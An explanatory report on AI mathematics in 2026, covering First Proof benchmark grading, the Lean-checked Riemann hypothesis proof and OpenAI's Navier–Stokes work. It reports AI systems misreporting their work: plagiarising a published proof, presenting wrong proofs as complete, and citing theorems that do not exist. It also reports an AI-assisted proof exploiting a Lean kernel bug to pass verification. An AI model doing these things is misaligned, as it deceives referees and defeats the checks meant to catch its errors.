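Three systems solved the problem, all by translating Schwartz's published proof. ProofCouncil's answer follows his paper line by line in places, using his terms "T-patterns" and "bends" and his labels B, T, D and H, but never cites it. UCLA's answer cites two much older papers about Möbius bands but not his. A referee who was evidently Schwartz found it "pretty shocking that mine is not" among them. Aletheia's logs in the Erdős study showed no direct copying, but the matching labels leave little doubt that ProofCouncil copied from Schwartz's paper, whether it remembered the paper from training or fetched it during the run.

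The other half of the problem is to construct bands only slightly longer than √3. ProofCouncil did this with six triangles. Its construction surprised the referees and, once they had worked it out without diagrams, impressed them. The verdict was minor revisions. The organizers write that a journal would probably have rejected the same manuscript at once for its missing attribution, and that they would have flagged a human author for plagiarism.

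Bad writing could also go without penalty. UCLA's answer to problem 7, which split the referees, uses the word "admissible" throughout without defining it. The referees worked out what it had to mean and found the argument correct, but agreed that the answer was not fit to publish.

### A wrong proof that looked finished

ChatGPT presented its answer to problem 5 as a complete proof, but all three referees rejected it. The problem concerns an equation for a quantity that spreads along an interval like heat, under constant random disturbance, with an extra push concentrated where its value is exactly zero. The question is whether the equation has at most one invariant distribution, meaning a probability distribution over the possible states that stays the same over time.

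The answer first shows that an invariant distribution μ exists, which is correct and already known. To show that μ is unique, it cites a theorem for the claim that, from every starting state, the process gives zero probability to any set of states that has probability zero under μ. But the theorem covers only almost every starting state, meaning all except a set that has probability zero under μ.

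For example, suppose a particle wanders at random inside one of two sealed rooms, and let μ be the uniform distribution over the left room. A particle that starts on the left stays there, and μ gives the right room probability zero, so the cited property holds for almost every start under μ. But the uniform distribution over the right room is also invariant. The property would rule out a second invariant distribution only if it held for every start, including those on the right. The proof therefore relied on the misquoted theorem for the one step that was hard to prove, and the organizers note that a non-expert would have struggled to find the error.

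ProofCouncil, working mainly with the same model, solved this problem. It used a recent technique to control the push at zero, and so proved the kind of property that ChatGPT had taken from the misquoted theorem. All three referees called the proof essentially flawless, and the organizers highlighted its novel approach, which differed from the contributors' own. ProofCouncil's attempt cost $313, compared with $11 for ChatGPT's failed one.

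Other errors were easier to catch. For problem 4, ChatGPT cited a theorem nearly identical to the statement to be proved, attributing it to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem. Guth's paper contains nothing like it. Referees repeatedly reported that answers went through routine steps in meticulous detail but hurried over the hardest one, appealing to "standard arguments" or citing a paper that did not contain the claim. Referees then have to find the key steps among pages of correct but unnecessary detail.

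### October 2026: three marks instead of one

In June, referees had to put a brilliant proof with a missing citation in the same category as a proof with a small mathematical error. In the third batch, they therefore graded correctness, clarity of exposition and attribution separately. According to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), the organizers again chose ten solved but unpublished problems, now with proofs of up to 12 pages. They tested five systems between October 2 and 5, allowing each 24 hours and no human input. On October 8 and 9, thirty referees met at Carnegie Mellon University to grade the anonymized answers.

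Two or three referees marked each answer on a scale from −1 to 1, and the organizers counted an answer as correct if its average mark for correctness was at least 0.5.

| System | Models used | Correct answers out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and Astra Pro, with Claude and Gemini models | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | One model, prompted directly | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
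| Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Every problem received at least one correct answer. Only ProofCouncil solved the problems "flow entropy" and "Tyurin mirrors". GPT-6 Astra solved "geodesic boundaries", the one problem ProofCouncil missed, with an average mark of 0.67. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each answered two more problems correctly than in June. For ProofCouncil, this is correct only if one credits it with the problem it lost to server errors. ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888 and GPT-6 Astra's $36, compared with about $3,200 and $117 in June.

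ProofCouncil did better than its main model alone but cost about fifty times as much, and the organizers worry that access to computing power could become a barrier to basic research. A harness does not always help, since MerLean also used GPT-6 Astra and solved three fewer problems than that model did on its own. The scores therefore can't be used to rank the underlying models.

Humanize was the first entrant built on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Its answers cost about $2,000 in total, and all of them contained major errors. The referees judged it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. The organizers plan to test open-weight systems separately in January 2027 to find out how they fail.

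Answers scored lower on attribution and exposition than on correctness. In June, the referees found missing or wrong references in more than half of the 39 answers. Citation has since improved substantially, but only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers had adequate citations, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's. The writing was generally weak, and even a system that solved nine problems out of ten often left readers to work out for themselves what it had done. *From Solvers to Research* notes that ProofCouncil received full marks for exposition on four answers, but about a third of its answers had a negative average.

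### The price of a wrong answer

In June a system lost nothing by submitting a bad proof. In October a wrong answer could score below zero for correctness, while a blank page or an admitted partial result scored exactly zero. Suppose that a sound proof earns 1 and an unsound one −1. A system that is right with probability p can then expect

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

from submitting, which is more than zero only if p is above one half. Without the penalty it would expect p, and would do best to submit everything.

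The penalty substitutes for the reputation that human authors risk when they send referees a faulty paper. A model has no reputation to lose, and it can in minutes produce a plausible proof that takes a specialist hours to refute. Of the 22 answers that failed in June, only a handful were presented as incomplete. One of the others, ProofCouncil's answer to problem 8, presented a crucial claim as a known fact, citing one reference that covered only a special case and another that was irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true and spent a lot of time trying to prove it themselves.

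Thirty specialists can spend two days refereeing fifty answers, but hardly anyone could arrange that for everything AI systems now produce. Two days before the referees met in October, OpenAI released AI-written results on 372 open problems, and only 42% of them had a complete Lean proof (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*). A system that reliably withheld its doubtful proofs would save readers more time than one that solved an extra problem but buried the solution among failed attempts.

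Siege declined to answer five of the ten problems, and three of its five answers were correct. A mathematician deciding what to read might well prefer that record to four correct answers in ten submissions, but the published ranking counts only correct answers. Siege would have scored the same 3 out of 10 if it had also submitted five worthless proofs, so only the average marks, which few people quote, give an incentive to hold back.

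Software could in principle do the first round of checking. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used the June referee reports to build a test for automatic proof checkers. It excluded one error-ridden system and every answer on which it counted the referees as divided, which left only 16 proofs. Jiang and colleagues, who include members of the UCLA team, built a harness called Ansatz in which one model proposes arguments and a separate model checks them. In one experiment, the proposing models checked their own work and rejected 3 of 831 submissions. A fresh checker then rejected 20 of 206 arguments that had passed. Ansatz's checker accepted full solutions to nine of the October problems, the same nine that ProofCouncil solved, but no expert has graded Ansatz's solutions.

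### Short problems with known answers

The uncertainty in a score of 9 out of 10 is large because there are only ten problems. *From Solvers to Research* points out that combining the batches would not help much, because both the problems and the marking changed between June and October.

The problems are also an unusual sample of research. Each has a proof of at most 12 pages, while many important theorems need far more. The June organizers looked for problems that the models they tried could not solve, so scores from that round may understate how well a system would do on a working mathematician's ordinary lemmas. But entrants know that somebody has already found a fairly short solution, and they often know what to prove. The statement of Schwartz's problem, for example, included the number √3. The open Erdős conjectures that Adamczewski and Bloom used came with no such assurances, which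 may partly explain why GPT-6 Astra did so much worse on them, though it also had to write those proofs in Lean.

Although the solutions are kept secret, systems can still draw on related published work. The organizers observed in June that systems did best when a problem resembled something in the literature, as Schwartz's did, and in October three of the five systems could search the web. Using related work is legitimate, since mathematicians read each other's papers too, but a correct answer may then show skill in adapting a known proof more than in finding a new one. The project also accepts unrestricted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose systems it tests, but it publishes the answers and the referee reports, so readers can check whether the grading was fair.

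Anonymous grading hides which system wrote an answer, but the referees know that a machine wrote all of them. In some June reports, referees judge the prose by how human it sounds. One objected to the phrase "it structurally mandates", and another praised an answer as the closest imitation of a real mathematician's writing. These reactions probably affect the marks for exposition more than those for correctness. First Proof could measure the effect by mixing the contributors' own solutions with the machines' answers, which would also show how often referees mark down a human proof for bad writing or missing citations.

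## The Riemann hypothesis: a proof checked by machines before anyone understood it

The First Proof problems had short solutions, and thirty specialists could read all the answers in two days. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that no panel of referees could have read. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, which he produced with Anthropic's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, although nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from beginning to end.

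### The zeros of the zeta function

The Riemann hypothesis concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. In the 18th century Leonhard Euler found that a sum over all whole numbers equals a product over all primes p:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + … = ∏ 1/(1 − p⁻ˢ)

The sum converges when s is a complex number with real part greater than 1. Bernhard Riemann extended the function ζ to every complex number except s = 1, and showed in 1859 that the points where it equals zero determine how the primes are distributed. Mathematicians call the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on trivial. All the others have a real part between 0 and 1. Riemann thought it very probable that this real part is always exactly ½, but he put the search for a proof aside after "some fleeting vain attempts" (quoted at the top of Aaronson's 2026 post, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved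 the Riemann Hypothesis*).

Each zero adds a wave to the count of primes, and a zero with real part β makes the count up to x swing by roughly x^β. The standard estimate for the number of primes below a trillion is too high by 38,263, out of about 37.6 billion. If every nontrivial zero has real part ½, such errors never grow much faster than the square root of x, which is a million when x is a trillion. A single zero with a larger real part would eventually cause far larger errors. Thousands of published theorems assume that no such zero exists, and the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for a proof since 2000.

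### What Alpöge released

Alpöge published the code with a four-page note and no paper. The archive has 175,187 files and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, with no comments to guide a reader (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Alpöge and Claude had also drafted a prose version of more than 250,000 pages, but Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" and did not release it (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). With no published prose proof, the code could not conflict with one, whereas Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the Lean proof of an OpenAI result does not match its paper.

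A specialist who had thought about the problem since his student days chose the direction of Claude's work, though accounts differ on how long the work took. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a press account of months of repeated work under expert guidance. The timeline in Alpöge's note is shorter, from October 6 to November 16.

The note gives the mathematics only in fragments. It starts from Sergei Stepanov's method for proving an analogue of the hypothesis for curves over finite fields, which are number systems with finitely many elements. Stepanov used polynomials that vanish to high multiplicity, as x³ vanishes three times over at zero. Multiplicity has no obvious meaning for the whole numbers. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating multiplicity with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that carry highly symmetric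 functions from one setting to another.

An online map of the code, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into three steps. The arithmetic step shows that certain combinations of sums over the primes up to x, less their expected values, stay below x^(½+9ε) for any small ε, throughout ranges of x from Y to Y^(3/2) with Y arbitrarily large. The analytic step shows that a zero with real part greater than ½ would sooner or later push such a sum above this bound, so no such zero exists. The third step uses the symmetry of the nontrivial zeros about the line of real part ½ to conclude that none lies to its left either. Lean has separately checked that the bound implies the hypothesis. The difficult part is proving the bound, which draws on several of the most technical areas of modern number theory.

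### Buzzard's four questions

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published a guide to claims that Lean has checked a theorem, the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He was writing about results that OpenAI had released in October, but his four questions apply to any Lean code, especially if an AI wrote it:

1. Does the formal statement match the theorem that mathematicians have in mind?
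2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

The Lean and Mathlib communities' joint certificate of November 21, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), uses these questions as its criteria and answers each in the proof's favour.

### The statement

Buzzard illustrates the danger of misstatement with a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, equivalent to this one:

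```lean
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

`Prop` marks a proposition, a claim that may be true or false. Here the claim is that xⁿ + yⁿ ≠ zⁿ for all natural numbers x, y and z and every n ≥ 3. Lean compiles the definition without an error, but the claim is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

A misstatement that makes a theorem false does limited damage, because it has no valid proof and people find the mistake when they try to write one. The dangerous misstatements are true but too easy to prove, like the version of Erdős problem 124 that Aristotle proved. Ruling them out can require reading a lot of code. When Axiom Math formalized the classification of finite simple groups in November, its statement depended on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them carefully.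 He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it, presumably because an error in defining one of the groups would usually leave that group off the list and make the theorem false.

The Riemann hypothesis posed no such problem, because Mathlib already contained it. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll describe how they built the library's theory of the zeta function, including a statement of the hypothesis, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025). Alpöge's main theorem uses the library's definition, which is equivalent to the following (each arrow means "implies"):

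```lean
def RH : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 → s ≠ 1 →
    (¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) → s.re = 1 / 2
```

The definition covers every complex number s at which ζ is zero, with two exceptions. The clause with −2(n + 1) excludes the trivial zeros, since n = 0, 1, 2, … gives −2, −4, −6 and so on. The clause `s ≠ 1` deals with the point where ζ has no value. A Lean function has to return something for every input, as subtraction on the natural numbers does, and the clause ensures that the arbitrary value at 1 cannot affect the hypothesis. The conclusion is that the real part of s is ½. Lean uses ordinary division for `1 / 2` because `s.re` is a real number; with natural numbers, the result would be 0.

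The name `riemannZeta` must also stand for the right function. Mathlib contains proofs that it equals Euler's sum wherever the real part of s exceeds 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. By a standard theorem of complex analysis, these two properties determine the function everywhere except at 1.

Anyone who still distrusts the definition can look at a consequence that doesn't involve ζ. Guy Robin proved in 1984 that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to an inequality about divisors. For every whole number n above 5,040, the divisors of n must add up to less than

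e^γ · n · log log n,

where e^γ is about 1.781. The divisors of 10,080 add up to 39,312, just under the limit of roughly 39,880. Those of 5,040 add up to 19,344, just over its limit of 19,237, which is why the inequality starts after that number. Maier reports that Alpöge's code, combined with an existing formalization, also yields Robin's inequality. That would be a strange accident if Mathlib had defined the wrong function.

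### Compiling the code

Lean compiles a project by checking every file and reporting an error if a step fails or something is missing. Compiling is routine for most projects, but it became hard once AI systems began to write millions of lines.

Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, released in September, was the first big example. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the proof's 13 million lines, he put them in a sandbox, an isolated part of his computer, because unknown code can in theory delete files. His machine soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the work until he had seen it compile, so the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled there. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, experts were satisfied with this formalization, but they had found that one of 26 textbooks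 Meta published in May was riddled with errors. By November 9 Anthropic could do in 30 hours what had taken 11 days in September.

Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compiled Alpöge's archive within hours. The public log in his *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) shows that all 175,187 modules (Lean's term for its files) had compiled without an error by 16:43 UTC on November 20. Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon University compiled the archive soon afterwards. By the next day dozens of people had done so, and all got the same export file, a plain record of the complete proof of about 62 gigabytes.

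### The same theorem, from the usual axioms

Lean code that compiles may still prove less than it seems to. A programmer can write `sorry` in place of a proof, and Lean will compile the file with only a warning. A programmer can also add an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and missing proofs show up in that list too.

The list for Alpöge's five main theorems contains only the three axioms that mathematicians using Lean routinely accept. The first makes two propositions equal if each implies the other, another lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as equal, and the third is a form of the axiom of choice.

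A fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows why this list matters. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) presents a few lines of code that Lean displayed with the marks of a correct proof. The code used a function that extracts part of a text. The function's definition says that a one-byte piece taken from an astronomically distant position is empty, but the fast compiled version returned the whole text. Lean could therefore prove both that the piece was empty and that it was not, and any statement follows from a contradiction. The kernel was not at fault. To use the compiled version, Ilunga needed an extra axiom that amounts to trusting the compiler, and that axiom appears in the list. The error affected every stable release of Lean up to 4.33.1, which Sutherland used to compile Alpöge's archive, so the absence of the extra axiom from the archive's list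 is evidence that its proof does not rely on this error.

Someone determined to deceive could also write a program that inserts unchecked theorems or changes how Lean interprets a statement, as Lean's manual warns. If a project replaced Mathlib's zeta function with one that is never zero, the main theorem would look the same on the screen but could be proved in one line. To rule this out, Sutherland compared all 8,322 Mathlib files in his copy with the official ones and found them identical byte for byte.

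A program called Comparator makes such tampering much harder. According to Lean's page for the tool, a user supplies a trusted challenge file that states the theorem without proving it, and Comparator tests whether the submitted solution proves exactly that statement using only permitted axioms. Members of the Lean community wrote a challenge file for the Riemann hypothesis that imports only Mathlib. Both Comparator and con-leche, a separately written program with its own comparison mode, found that Alpöge's theorem matched the statement in that file.

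These tools do not check whether the intermediate steps make sense to a reader. A blog post, Number 10's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), mentions critics who found vacuous definitions in the archive. Such definitions would mislead anyone trying to learn from the code, but they cannot undermine the final theorem, because a kernel uses each definition as written, whatever its name suggests.

### A bug in the kernel

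The kernel bug that Lean's developers fixed in July 2026 could let a false proof pass all the checks described so far. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Nobody had disproved the conjecture. Kumar's code exploited the bug, as Lean's chief architect explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), published on August 1.

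Lean users define a new type of object by listing the ways to build one, and the definition can include parameters that none of them use. When one such definition was nested inside another, the kernel dropped the unused parameters without checking them. A program could put a nonsensical expression in one of these parameters and make the kernel accept a proof of a contradiction. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short example on July 28, and the developers had a fix within an hour of his report.

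Kumar's proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a second kernel that Chris Bailey wrote separately in the language Rust. Nanoda did check the unused parameters, but it had an unrelated bug, and the proof put its invalid reasoning in an expression that neither kernel rejected. A report of the nanoda bug had been public shortly before. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report. A second kernel is excellent protection against honest mistakes, since two programs are unlikely to share one by chance, but it protects less well against an author, human or machine, who searches both for weaknesses.

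In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has yet to see an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody asked it to. He still thought that only a checker with its own proof of correctness would settle the matter, and he had just finished one, con-leche, when Alpöge made his announcement. Its correctness proof is relative to set theory, so the checker could accept a false theorem only if the usual foundations of mathematics were inconsistent. A machine checked this proof too, so some circularity remains, but a mistake would now have to go undetected in two quite different places.

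The proof behind con-leche also addresses the worry that Lean's logic might be unsound even if its programmers made no errors. Lean uses type theory, which Bertrand Russell introduced after discovering in 1901 that one cannot consistently speak of the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. In type theory, writing down such a set is a syntax error. Hales reassures colleagues who are used to set theory by citing a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner. The paper translates set theory into a logic like Lean's, and a version of that logic back into set theory with some very large infinite sets added.

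Sutherland's log, last updated at 22:05 UTC on November 20, records how far the various programs had got.

| Check | Result by 22:05 UTC |
|---|---|
| Lean's kernel, module by module | Accepted all 175,187 |
| nanoda, full export | Accepted in 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche, full export | Accepted in 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| lean4lean, module by module | Accepted all 175,187, five of them only after Sutherland raised a step limit |
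| Lean's default and "paranoid" kernels, full export | Still running |
| Comparator, complete run | Statements and axioms passed, kernels still running |

Older versions of con-leche and the related con-ron had declined the proof because they did not support one of its type definitions, not because they had found an error.

The certificate of November 21 lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof, but according to Maier, that kernel was still working through the export on the morning of November 22. The certificate may have meant the module-by-module check, which the same kernel had finished on the first day. A shorter proof soon made the difference unimportant. On November 25 Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. *Alpöge/Claude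 proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a complete Comparator run on this version at the University of Waterloo. After five hours, all six kernels had accepted the same five theorems.

### How independent were the checks?

Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Breitner had used Claude to build an early prototype of a checker, which he later abandoned. Claude had therefore helped to find, shorten and check the proof, whereas journals don't let authors help referee their own papers. Anthropic also had a lot at stake, since its shares had begun trading the day before the announcement. In his note, Alpöge calls the cynical interpretation of this timing false.

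But Claude Code's task was to start programs and record their output, which does not require a referee's judgement. A kernel returns the same result for a file whoever starts it. An agent could still run the wrong version, skip a step or misreport a result. A single log would not rule this out, but repeating the checks mostly does. Sutherland published the export with a digital fingerprint and the exact commands, so anyone with a large enough machine can repeat the fastest check in a few minutes. The kernels also worked from the export file, which contains no executable code, so a malicious instruction in the archive could not have interfered with them.

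The six kernels amount to fewer than six independent checks. Two belong to Lean itself. The part of lean4lean that handles type definitions was translated from the official kernel's, and in July it had the same bug. According to Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, con-ron is a Rust version of con-leche. The most valuable checks are probably those by nanoda and con-leche, which had both accepted the entire proof on the first evening. For the theorem to be false, the official kernel, nanoda and con-leche would all have to contain errors that let this particular proof pass, and con-leche's correctness proof would have to be wrong as well.

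A proof assistant's kernel cannot check whether a formal statement means what mathematicians intend. That check did not depend on Claude, because experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, which is short enough for any number theorist to examine.

### What the theorems cover, and the prize

Besides the classical hypothesis, Alpöge's archive proves its analogue for Dirichlet L-functions. These functions resemble ζ but attach a repeating pattern of weights to the terms of the sum. The simplest useful example is

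L(s) = 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …,

in which even numbers have weight 0 and odd numbers have weight 1 or −1, depending on whether they leave a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4. Its zeros govern how evenly the primes divide between those two remainders. The theorem is that all such functions, for every modulus, have their nontrivial zeros on the line of real part ½.

Alpöge calls this the generalized Riemann hypothesis, but many mathematicians use that name for a much larger family of L-functions, and his theorems do not cover the rest of that family. The communities' certificate covers only the classical hypothesis, whereas Sutherland and Rubinstein checked all five theorems.

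The Clay Mathematics Institute requires more than a correct proof before it considers awarding its $1 million prize. The solution must appear in a refereed publication of worldwide repute or an equivalent outlet, at least two years must pass, and the mathematical community must generally accept it. A code archive with a four-page note probably does not qualify as a publication, in which case the two-year wait has not begun. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) likewise lists a full exposition and the institute's recognition as still missing.

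The waiting period suits written proofs, because people find errors in them slowly. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, notes that checking a major proof normally takes months. Two more years would add very little to confidence in the Lean proof's correctness, but would give mathematicians time to work out how the proof works.

### Attempts to read the proof

That work is at an early stage. Alpöge admits that he has not mastered large parts of the argument. He expects others to simplify it enormously and plans to write a proper account. Tao ranked the result as the least digested of three AI-assisted results announced that day. Rubinstein worked with Claude and two other AI systems to write a 265-page guide to the argument, covering only the zeta function, which he has posted. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces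 that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright.

Earlier AI results related to the hypothesis had been easier to understand. While trying to prove it, Claude had found a partial result about the zeros, which Anthropic published in August. Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, studied how the result related to previous work, and a Lean version passed Comparator. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that in October human experts worked through an AI proof of a weakened form of the hypothesis, which allows the zeros to lie within some distance of the line on either side.

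Some philosophers deny that the archive is a proof. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, define a proof as something that people can share, understand and gain insight from. By that definition, Alpöge has not yet produced one. But the definition does not affect whether the theorem is true, and mathematicians can use a true theorem without understanding why it holds. Every published result that assumed the hypothesis for ζ or for Dirichlet L-functions no longer needs the assumption. However, mathematicians cannot yet apply the method to other problems, which is usually the main benefit of a proof this difficult.

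### Masullo's draft

A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, a Stanford professor and president of the American Mathematical Society, posted another proposed proof of the generalized hypothesis. Alessandro Masullo had worked on it for 12 years without AI. Brian Conrad, also at Stanford, had been reading Masullo's 940-page draft, *The Music of the Primes*, for months. The plan had been to spend another year revising it and showing it to more experts. Conrad said Vakil and Masullo had to choose between disclosing an unfinished paper and watching an AI company take the credit first.

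Unlike Alpöge's code, the draft has a strategy that its author can explain. 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想一夜被“证明”两次，人类和AI都没赢* (2026) outlines it. In 1998 Alain Connes expressed the link between primes and zeros as a trace formula, which uses an infinite counterpart of the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. His version worked for only finitely many primes at once. Masullo extends it to all primes by arguing that all but finitely many pieces of the calculation contribute nothing. He then measures functions so coarsely that only zeros in a narrow strip around the line of real part ½ can appear in the formula. Finally, he lets the strip shrink and concludes that there are no zeros anywhere else.

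About eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil added that several people had written to him about problems they had found in it using AI models. According to Number 10, Conrad said that the draft was "undergoing major revision" and that experts could not yet judge whether the method succeeds. The reported problems may be gaps that Masullo can fill, but readers with AI tools had raised them within hours, in a text that a leading specialist had been studying for months. They could do so because Masullo had written the argument in prose for people to follow.

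Masullo's proof may be wrong even though his theorem is now known to be true, and it would be hard to settle the question using Lean. An attempt to formalize the draft might fail because of the translator's mistakes, or succeed despite gaps in the proof, since an AI system could fill any gap by citing Alpöge's theorem.

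## OpenAI's autumn 2026 releases: when the paper and the code prove different things

When an AI system translates a written proof into Lean, it can fill gaps in the argument or replace the argument altogether, and Lean will accept the result as long as the new proof is valid. Many of the results OpenAI released in September and October 2026 came with both a paper and Lean code, so it was natural to treat the code as a check on the paper.

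### A fluid that breaks down

On September 8, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is on the same list of million-dollar Clay problems as the Riemann hypothesis. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the velocity u and pressure p of a fluid that nobody can compress:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + ν∆u + f,  ∇ · u = 0

The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. The right side adds up the forces on it, which are pressure, internal friction (with viscosity ν) and any external force f, such as stirring. Friction smooths out differences in velocity. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that solutions exist in a generalized sense, but mathematicians could not tell whether friction always keeps the motion smooth or whether the speed can grow without limit in a finite time, a breakdown called a singularity.

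The main theorem of OpenAI's *Finite time blowup for Navier–Stokes* is that a singularity can form in a fluid that starts at rest. For every positive viscosity, there is a smooth force, acting only in a bounded region and for a limited time, that makes the velocity unbounded as time t approaches 1. The fluid's total kinetic energy stays bounded.

One can make any incompressible flow satisfy the equations by defining f as whatever is needed to balance the other terms. The difficulty is that when the velocity becomes infinite, the force usually does too. OpenAI's model designed a vortex in which the separate terms become infinite but cancel, so that the remaining force is smooth. If τ = 1 − t is the time left, the vortex's core has a radius of about τ^(1/2), a height of about τ^(1/2−h) and a speed of about τ^(−1/2−h), where h is a fixed number between 0 and 1/100. The core's volume is then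 about τ^(3/2−h). Multiplying by the square of the speed gives an energy of about

τ^(3/2−h) · τ^(−1−2h) = τ^(1/2−3h),

which shrinks to zero. The fluid can therefore move arbitrarily fast on a finite budget of energy, because less and less of it does so. Where the core meets the calmer fluid around it, the forces do not balance, and holding this basic flow together would take an infinite force. The model added rapidly oscillating pulses there, whose own transport of momentum cancels the infinite part.

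The official prize problem, as stated by Charles Fefferman, asks for a proof of any one of four statements. Statements A and B say that fluid motion without an external force always stays smooth, either in unlimited space or in a space that repeats periodically. Statements C and D say that motion in these two settings can break down under a suitably chosen smooth force. OpenAI proved C and D, so its theorem answers the problem as written. But *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that most people who speak of the Navier–Stokes problem mean the versions without a force. The new theorem does not settle those, since a fluid that breaks down under a carefully chosen force might never do so without one. OpenAI says in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that it does not intend to claim the prize.

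About 10,000 agents, copies of a model working in parallel, found the proof in 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages along the way. OpenAI had asked some groups to prove smoothness and others to prove breakdown. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to formalize the result and check it in Lean. The written proof is 166 pages long, but outsiders did not have to work through it before believing the theorem. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues write in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that there seems to be little doubt about it, although they find the written proof mostly incomprehensible.

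The attribution was harder to settle. A day before the announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had posted Lean-verified proofs of similar breakdowns in two related systems, one of which was the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, with an external force. OpenAI acknowledges that it began its effort on September 1 after hearing a rumour, which it later connected to their work, and recognizes their priority on the forced Euler equations. It denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before publication, but says it cannot rule out, though it thinks it unlikely, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Lean cannot help with a dispute like this one, but it did affect who published what. Computational Complexity noted that Buckmaster held back a further result because Lean had not yet verified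 it.

### Another route to the same theorem

Bastounis and colleagues compared OpenAI's paper with its code and found that parts of the two do not match. They first distinguish two tasks that are both called autoformalization. In the easier one, an AI system starts with a correct Lean statement of a theorem and uses the written proof as a guide to produce a proof that Lean accepts. The system revises its code until Lean reports no errors, but nothing in this process compares the reasoning in the code with that in the paper. The harder task is to translate the paper itself, so that each definition, lemma and argument in the code corresponds to one in the text.

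A small experiment shows the risk of mistaking the easier task for the harder one. A user gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, and asked for a Lean version. The proof factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but at x = 0 this product is −1 and the polynomial is 1. ChatGPT wrote a Lean proof using the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted it, which establishes that the theorem is true, but the user's proof is still wrong.

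In the Navier–Stokes paper, the mismatch that is easiest to follow concerns Lemma 8.6. There the proof has to solve

(√2 − 1) ∂φ/∂y₁ + ∂φ/∂y₂ = F

for the function φ. F is a smooth function with average zero that repeats with period 1 in both directions. The proof also needs to know how large φ and its derivatives can be. The paper bounds the derivatives of φ up to order m using the derivatives of F up to order m + 4. The closest theorem in the Lean code uses derivatives of F up to order m + 5.

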